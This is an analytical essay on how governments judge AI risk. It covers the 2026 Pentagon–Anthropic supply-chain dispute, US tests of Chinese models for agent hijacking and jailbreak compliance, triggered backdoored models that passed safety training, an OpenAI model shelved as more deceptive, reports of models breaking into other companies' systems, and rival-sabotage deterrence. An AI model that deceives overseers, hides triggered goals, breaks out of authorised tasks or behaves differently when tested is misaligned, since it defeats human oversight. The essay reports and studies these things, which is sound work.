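In the spring of 2026, the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude from its systems while American forces were using it to help choose targets in Iran. Defense Secretary Hegseth had declared Claude's developer, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) describes this label as typically reserved for companies from countries the United States regards as adversaries. Anthropic is American, so the case shows that a government in conflict can become suspicious of AI from its own country. It is less clear whether officials were worried about the model itself or only about the people who made it.

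### What the designation does

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that a global computer industry had left the armed forces open to attack through the products they bought. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. A network switch with hidden code that copied messages to a foreign government would be an obvious example. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the law named foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

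The second law, from 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. Hegseth made a separate designation under each law, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company had to challenge the designations in different courts, and the laws' different wording largely explains why it won in one and lost in the other.

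A designated company cannot supply the military systems concerned, directly or as a subcontractor. Before imposing this ban, the secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The 2010 law does not let him bar the company from supplying other government agencies or forbid military contractors from dealing with it on unrelated business. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that designation under this law would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, even to write software for a military system.

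### From a contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month check and, in July 2025, a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

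In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted to keep those on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that operate without human involvement. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in either. So the two sides may have disagreed less about what the Pentagon planned to do than about who would decide. Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles.

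On February 24, 2026, he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied both that Claude was a danger to national security and that it was essential.

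Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some of them up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and forbade companies that worked with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised this ban.

The formal decision followed on March 3 and relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to an agreement.

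Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the designation under the 2010 law. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who weighed financial harm to one company against having a court tell the Pentagon how to obtain AI "during an active military conflict".

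In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors in mid-July, telling them to remove the company's products from the software behind their weapons and control systems by September 1 or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official called this guidance temporary and said the order to purge Anthropic across the department was absolute.

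### Two rulings and a dissent

On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that the 2010 law didn't fit Anthropic, because it is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Michael had written the memo that was supposed to justify the decision one business day after Hegseth announced it. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.

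On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. In an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected a contract term.

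Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She thought Congress had not meant it to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

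Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, though *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that day that it probably would. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

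### What officials said they feared

Michael's first fear was that Anthropic would interfere in military decisions. He said the company wanted an "approval role", citing its leaders' suggestion in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the executive's question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software.

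Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Still, a commander about to risk lives has good reason to want to be sure a tool will work. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical product. Even Lawfare, whose early analysis found serious legal problems with the ban, accepted that there were concerns about the reliability of Claude's supplier.

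The memo also said that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle. Anthropic answered that once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not access it or see what users asked it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new version, which the Pentagon would test before use. The government produced no evidence against this. On March 17 Michael had warned the California court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his second statement, a week later, discussed only updates.

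The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of its model to reflect the company's moral and political judgments. The D.C. Circuit majority found a related argument persuasive. It accepted that Anthropic might have no off switch, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military cannot keep using models "trapped in amber".

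Poisoning a model is technically possible. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic's own researchers trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training didn't remove the fault. The Pentagon's tests might therefore miss a poisoned model. But any supplier could poison a model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Lin observed that this left the government with only the claim that officials could not trust this particular company.

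Anthropic's open refusal could count for or against the company. Suppose that one supplier in 1,000 would secretly sabotage its model, and that 10% of honest suppliers would publicly reject a contract term like the Pentagon's. Saboteurs might prefer to sign and avoid attention. If only 1% of them would refuse, a refusal lowers the chance of sabotage to about 1 in 10,000. But if strong convictions lead companies both to refuse and to interfere later, perhaps half of saboteurs would refuse, and the chance rises to about 1 in 200. Michael takes roughly the second view in his memo, but he gives no example of Anthropic interfering with a military operation, so there is little reason to prefer his view to the first.

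### The values in the model

The government had concerns about Claude's behaviour as well as the company's. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, under which it should, for example, balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and respect privacy and political freedom. The court noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The military version has fewer restrictions than the commercial one.

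A model trained in this way might refuse a lawful order even if nobody at Anthropic wanted it to. That possibility was the closest the government came to suspecting the model itself. Hegseth's comparison with Raytheon fails here, because a missile has no training that could make it refuse a target. But the court treated Claude's values as one of the ways Anthropic controls it. If Claude refused to help with mass surveillance, it would frustrate the Pentagon by doing what its developer intended. The Pentagon could learn of that conflict by reading Anthropic's constitution and its contract, but neither document would reveal a goal that Claude had picked up by accident.

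Parts of Michael's memo sound like they describe misalignment. He wrote of "hidden biases" and "drift", in which Claude might get worse over time. But he thought drift would come from new data Anthropic introduced, and he called the model a black box "controlled by a hostile party". At the May hearing, Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao also raised the Pentagon's concern that Claude was opaque. Judge Lin's detailed account of the government's case includes no argument that Claude might pursue a goal that neither the company nor the Pentagon had chosen.

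That concern came from Anthropic, which was more suspicious of Claude on this question than the Pentagon was. Citing the company's evidence, Lin recorded as undisputed that models like Claude can give answers that diverge from their trainers' goals. The risk grows when the models act with little supervision. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In January he wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

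In refusing, Anthropic also said that dropping the two restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values", and it objected to mass surveillance at least as much because of gaps in the law as because of faults in the model. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that elected officials should settle such questions. But it could have rejected Anthropic's politics and still investigated its warning about reliability. CNAS thinks the dispute arose partly from disagreement about how to deal with unreliable or misaligned models in military use.

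### Why agencies kept using Anthropic's models

About five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, used it on an "experimental" basis to test the military's networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed official told The New York Times that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". In April senior White House officials also discussed working with Anthropic on the model.

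Judge Lin thought this was inconsistent with any real fear that Anthropic would poison its models. If she is right, the designation was a punishment and is poor evidence of any vigilance. But people sometimes use a tool they distrust because they would be worse off without it. The Pentagon did carry out much of the ban. Officials said that by August nearly all the military systems that had used Claude, including Maven, had switched to other models.

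The exception for Mythos also makes some technical sense. If a model finds a possible way into an enemy network, NSA staff can test it. They would find it much harder to spot a subtle error in an analysis of the enemy's intentions. Using a model to defend the Pentagon's own networks is less safe, because a disloyal or misaligned model could leave some weaknesses out of its report, and staff would have nothing to test. Officials who seriously suspected sabotage would presumably have been most reluctant to use Mythos for defense.

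Officials kept using the company's AI largely because they feared falling behind other countries. Rivalry therefore counted both for and against the company, since officials cited the needs of war when they banned it and the danger from foreign rivals when they made an exception.

### A new supplier and the same kind of model

The case shows that a country in conflict can suspect its own AI. Officials acted against an American company on thin evidence, a week after praising its product. They required far less evidence than the German navy did to distrust Enigma.

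The dispute began months before the fighting in Iran, so the war did not start it. The war's effect is clearest in the April ruling, in which the appeals court was reluctant to interfere during a conflict. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "betrayal" and promised to replace it with a "more patriotic service", which also fits Coser's account of groups that become intolerant of dissent when they are fighting. Anthropic was more like Coser's heretic than his renegade, since Amodei said he was defending democratic values.

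The remedy is the clearest evidence that officials were worried about Anthropic's influence rather than misalignment. Replacing Claude with another company's model removes that influence, but the new model also learned its behaviour through training and could have picked up a wrong goal too. Someone worried about misalignment would want to test the replacement at least as carefully as Claude. A Pentagon official instead boasted that the department had put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release. Four days may be enough to check that a model works and is secure, but it leaves little time to look for a goal that affects the model's behaviour only under unusual conditions.

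The Pentagon did have a partial check on its models. Before it installed each new Claude, its staff and outside cloud companies gave the model tasks resembling real ones and compared the answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests, so they were independent and might catch some misalignment as well as tampering. But the Pentagon was already testing Claude this way before it fell out with the company, and the tests would be less useful if a model could tell it was being tested.

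Suspicion of a supplier can also make misalignment harder to find. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude or how Claude answers. This protects secrets, but it also prevents the people who know the model best from noticing when it behaves strangely. The US Navy had a similar problem when it hid the magnetic exploder from its own crews. In a brief to the California court, 38 people who work on AI said the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A supplier that saw Anthropic lose its contracts might well hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its own model was not ready for a task.

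The dispute could also have a benefit. Michael said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely so heavily on a single company. If the Pentagon can now replace one model with another in a few weeks, a commander who suspects that a model is misaligned has less to lose by switching it off. But the dispute gave the Pentagon no new way to find reasons to suspect a model. If Anthropic had accepted the contract term in February, Claude would probably have stayed on the military's networks, whatever goals it had learned.

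## What Washington and Beijing fear in each other's AI and in their own

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how officials treated one American supplier. Judging whether officials are harder on a rival's AI than on their own requires comparing what they look for in each. This is possible for the United States and China because an American agency has tested models from both countries and published some of the results. The two countries are not at war, so the comparison is evidence only about peacetime rivalry.

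### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the benchmarks.

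CAISI also tested how easily people could misuse the models. It ran them as agents in a simulated environment and exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on the American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

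All of these faults involve somebody's intentions, and none of them is misalignment. A hijacked agent serves an attacker, a jailbroken model serves a malicious user, and CAISI treated the party narratives as a sign of foreign influence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The president's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to look for security weaknesses and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, so CAISI was unlikely to look for a goal that DeepSeek had not intended.

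The next evaluation was narrower. In the spring of 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only for ability and cost, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI converts models' abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind. This is a reasonable way to measure a race, but it doesn't measure alignment, because a misaligned model that solved every task would also get a high score.

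CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, reports that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building software exploits. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. On average, Kimi K3, another Chinese model, reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

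CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, but it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. American officials therefore held the complete weights of a Chinese model but not those of the American models, which reversed the home side's usual advantage. CAISI could have searched GLM-5.2's weights for a hidden goal, though without the training data. But its stated aims were to assess capabilities, security and safeguards, and the tests it lists do not include a search for misalignment.

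In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models in American companies, after a seven-month investigation. The committees feared that the United States would come to depend on these models as it once depended on cheap Huawei equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove. They also feared what hackers might do with models whose safeguards anyone can strip out for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

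The committees found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can "differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They explained their concern about behaviour by pointing to the priorities and choices of the developers, who increasingly "answer to Beijing". So although the finding could also describe misalignment, the committees were worried about what Chinese developers might put into a model on purpose, or at Beijing's request. Their first set of recommendations, headed "Build the American Alternative", would deal with that problem, but not with a fault that training can produce in any country.

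### American tests of American models

In May 2026 the US government signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier policy of innovating quickly, without guardrails, to beat China. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. The law firm Pillsbury says the government would have access for up to 30 days before a model went to other trusted partners, and the director of the NSA would decide which models qualified.

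According to The Next Web, the companies had objected that compulsory testing would put them at a disadvantage against Chinese firms that faced no such requirement. The order made the testing voluntary. Rivalry with China therefore helped to weaken this check on American models but did not prevent it.

The government has said little about the tests. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies both the tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and the threshold for covering a model. The detailed framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The reported criteria suggest that officials want to find out how well a model can hack, as they did with Kimi K3, so they seem to treat the two countries' models alike on this point. The classified tests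 could also cover misalignment, but nothing in the reported criteria suggests that they do.

A hacking test might still reveal misalignment by accident, as OpenAI's did in July. But an examiner who only wanted to measure hacking ability might count a breakout as a good result.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the review would leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Xinhua, China's state news agency, specified in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the framework exempted American open-weight models and asked only the makers of closed American models to submit them. Chinese developers were outside the scheme altogether, so the exemption was not leniency towards China, even though many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Few Chinese developers would have wanted to show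 the NSA an unreleased model, but CAISI could test their open models once they were public.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defined a covered model as closed, state of the art and a risk to national security. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models lagged behind the best closed ones, so officials may have thought that no American open model was yet good enough at hacking to need a review. Dahlkamp and colleagues add that the White House was trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the country would lose the technology race to Beijing. Exempting open models was difficult to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall one once people have copied it. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), citing WIRED, reported about a week later that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached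 the frontier.

CAISI has meanwhile become less able to act as an independent check. In June, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. CAISI still published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. In an August letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also said one head of the centre had been forced out in April after four days and another had resigned in July after three months.

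By November the US government's AI testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It had also apparently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This might get their warnings to the president's staff faster, but it also brings them closer to people who want American AI to win and might not welcome a finding that the leading American model was unsafe.

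### Who looked for misalignment

American companies have searched their own models for misalignment more openly than their government has. On September 28 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

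This counts against the claim that rivalry stops people from looking for such faults. OpenAI was competing with other American and Chinese companies, yet it held back a product that no enemy had interfered with because of how the product behaved.

But OpenAI had set the standard, run the tests and made the decision itself. The German navy also judged its own cipher, and always concluded that it was secure. The Hugging Face break-in two months earlier had given OpenAI a reason to be stricter. The decision also did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

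METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a more independent review on October 20. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance will weaken as the models become more capable. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

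METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR this access, but METR was still examining an argument that Anthropic had written.

The US government did react when American models visibly got out of control. Xinhua's August article mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems. Tucker (2026) reported on August 5, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticised the approach as ad hoc, while the companies offered ideas that would preserve their federal contracts.

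The administration responded about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. That was fast for a fault in the country's own technology, especially since the defence secretary had accepted "imperfect alignment" in January for the sake of speed. But the models had already broken into somebody's computers, so officials did not have to look for the problem. The measures are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are meant to find misaligned models or only to contain them.

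The published concern about AI models developing goals of their own is mostly about American models, and it comes mostly from the companies that built them and a few outside specialists. American officials' suspicions about Chinese AI are about its developers, who they worry will steal from American ones, spread propaganda, arm hackers and make American companies dependent on them. On this evidence, Americans have done nearly the opposite of what the claim about wartime vigilance predicts, which is that they would suspect Chinese models of misalignment sooner than their own.

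This may only mean that people find misalignment where they look for it. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their models in training and in use, and they have staff who study misbehaviour. The result also fits the weaker version of the claim when applied to officials rather than companies, because US officials seem to neglect misalignment in both countries' models unless an incident forces them to act.

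### What Beijing has said

On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges facing global AI governance. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

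The essay's title concerns the whole world, and its warning, as reported, covers frontier models in general, without singling out American models or exempting Chinese ones. The best-known examples of models breaking their limits in 2026 were American, so Chinese readers may well have thought of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the essay was partly an appeal for international rules, it also served Chinese diplomacy. But a writer who wanted only to embarrass the United States would more likely have blamed American companies than a danger that Chinese models share.

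The planned standards are better evidence of vigilance toward China's own AI, because Chinese regulators have the most power over AI that companies build or use in China. But a promise of standards is little guide to what inspectors will test. "Safety" could mean censorship, data protection or resistance to hackers, and a developer could meet strict standards on all three without checking what goals its model had learned.

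In August the Chinese company Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai said this was necessary because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The delay, like the American review, was a response to what people might do with the model. Z.ai did the checking itself, as OpenAI did.

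Each government also worries that the other will benefit from its technology. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that both had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. Washington was likely to put Chinese companies on its list of restricted foreign firms to protect investment in American models, and Beijing was considering limits on exporting Chinese AI. A government with this worry may restrict who can see its models, leaving fewer outsiders able to find faults in them.

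### Stopping a rival's dangerous AI by sabotage

If each side neglects misalignment in its own AI, its rival might act as a check. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states have a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The rival could lose control of it in the rush to build it, endangering every other state, or keep control and dominate them.

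Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state spies on the other's most advanced AI projects and threatens to sabotage any that looks like a bid for dominance. The sabotage might begin with secret interference in the model's training and escalate to an attack on the data centre. Because each government expects its project to be sabotaged, neither tries to race ahead. Under MAIM, states threaten to wreck a project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

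To keep such a contest from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate. They also want data centres built far from cities and more openness about what happens inside them. They believe the great powers are already close to this situation because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

MAIM has two features that domestic checks often lack. A foreign government has no money or reputation at stake in the project, so it has no reason to defend the project as the Bureau of Ordnance defended its torpedo. It also need not establish whether the rival's AI is misaligned, since a successful and obedient superintelligence would frighten it just as much. MAIM is similar to a lock on a nuclear weapon, which stops an unauthorised officer whatever his reasons.

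The main difficulty is seeing what the rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies would mostly track computing power, chips and data centres, which are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less of all three, partly because of better algorithms. Progress may also come in sudden jumps, leaving no time to observe it and respond. Work spread across many laboratories is hard to follow. Spying could also provoke a crisis, because information that shows how far a rival has got may help the spy's country catch up.

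These problems could lead analysts to overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In the article's example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project and China retaliates. Alternatively, the analysts miss a new model design and do nothing until it is too late. Each government may also expect its rival to attack once the rival suspects a breakthrough, and so decide to attack first, as in the spiral model.

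False alarms would be common even with fairly good intelligence. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival's project is out of control, that spies would notice this 60% of the time, and that they would raise a false alarm in 5% of the years when the project was under control. Then only about 20% of alarms would be true, or 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.049). If a government sabotaged the project after every alarm, about four in five of its attacks would hit a project that was under control.

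These numbers are probably generous for misalignment. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't detect a model's goal. A spy inside the company might read its safety reports, but if a misaligned model had fooled its developers, those reports would be reassuring. The spy would then repeat the developers' mistake rather than provide an independent check. Even OpenAI's staff misjudged the alert they received in June.

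MAIM could also make misalignment harder to deal with at home. A government that admitted it was losing control of a model would give its rival a reason to attack, so it would want to keep the problem secret. And if a state expects its rival to secretly interfere with training, its engineers may blame sabotage when a model behaves oddly. They could spend months looking for an intruder, much as the German navy looked for radar. They might sometimes be right, which would make the habit hard to break.

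Hendrycks and colleagues propose other measures besides sabotage. They treat loss of control as a separate problem and call for attacking AI systems in tests to uncover unforeseen faults. AI Frontiers considers MAIM worth improving and suggests that governments track algorithms and data as well as hardware and set clear thresholds for acting. Better tracking of algorithms would give a government more warning of a rival's progress, but it might still reveal little about the goals of the rival's model.

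### Would a state learn from its rival's failure?

A state that discovered its rival's AI was misaligned might decide that the usual ways of training AI are unreliable and examine its own models, or it might decide that the rival was careless.

The lesson an analyst draws depends on what she already thinks of the rival. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the methods both countries use tend to produce a certain fault. If they do, 40% of leading models have it, and if they don't, only 5% do. Before she learns anything about the rival's model, she should put the chance that her own side's model has the fault at 22.5%. If she then learns that the rival's model has it, the chance that the shared methods tend to produce it rises to about 89%, and the chance that her own side's model has it rises to about 36%.

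Now suppose she thinks the rival is so incompetent that its model would have had a 40% chance of the fault whatever the methods were like. She then learns nothing about the methods from the news, so her estimate for her own model stays at 22.5%. She has reasoned correctly from her assumptions, but her low opinion of the rival has made the warning useless to her.

The history of enemy images suggests that wartime vigilance could easily target the enemy's AI rather than one's own. John Foster Dulles read conciliatory Soviet acts as signs of weakness, and an official who thought that way about China would have a ready explanation for a Chinese AI accident. When the German navy failed to break an American cipher machine, it took the failure only as reassurance about Enigma.

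American officials have good reason to think that Chinese and American models could share faults. In September the NSA and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on American models' answers, a technique called distillation. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The House committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from American models. If that is true, a Chinese model that behaved strangely might have acquired the fault from an American one, so an investigator should check both.

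The committees' warning about ordinary evaluations would also apply to American models. A month before they published it about Chinese models, METR had said something very similar about Anthropic's methods. The committees were investigating Chinese AI, so their focus on it does not prove that they trusted American models. But a reader of their report could conclude that hidden behaviour is mainly a Chinese problem.

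There is a little evidence of a better response in China. When Xinhua mentioned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems, it presented the break-ins as a sign of the risks of AI's rapid development, though it could have used them to mock American engineering. If the November warning in Qiushi, the party's leading journal, also drew on these American cases, then it too treated a rival's failures as a warning about AI in general. But this evidence is only one sentence in a news report and one essay, and neither shows that a Chinese developer tested its own model in response.

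Public incidents are also the easiest to learn from. Chinese readers knew about the American break-ins because the companies had announced them. If a spy had found out instead, his government would probably have kept the news secret to protect him, and the engineers who could check their own models for the same fault might never have heard. The American executive order lets officials share the classified threshold for its hacking tests with developers only "as appropriate". A report about a misaligned Chinese model would probably be at least as secret, and someone would have to decide that American companies needed to see it.
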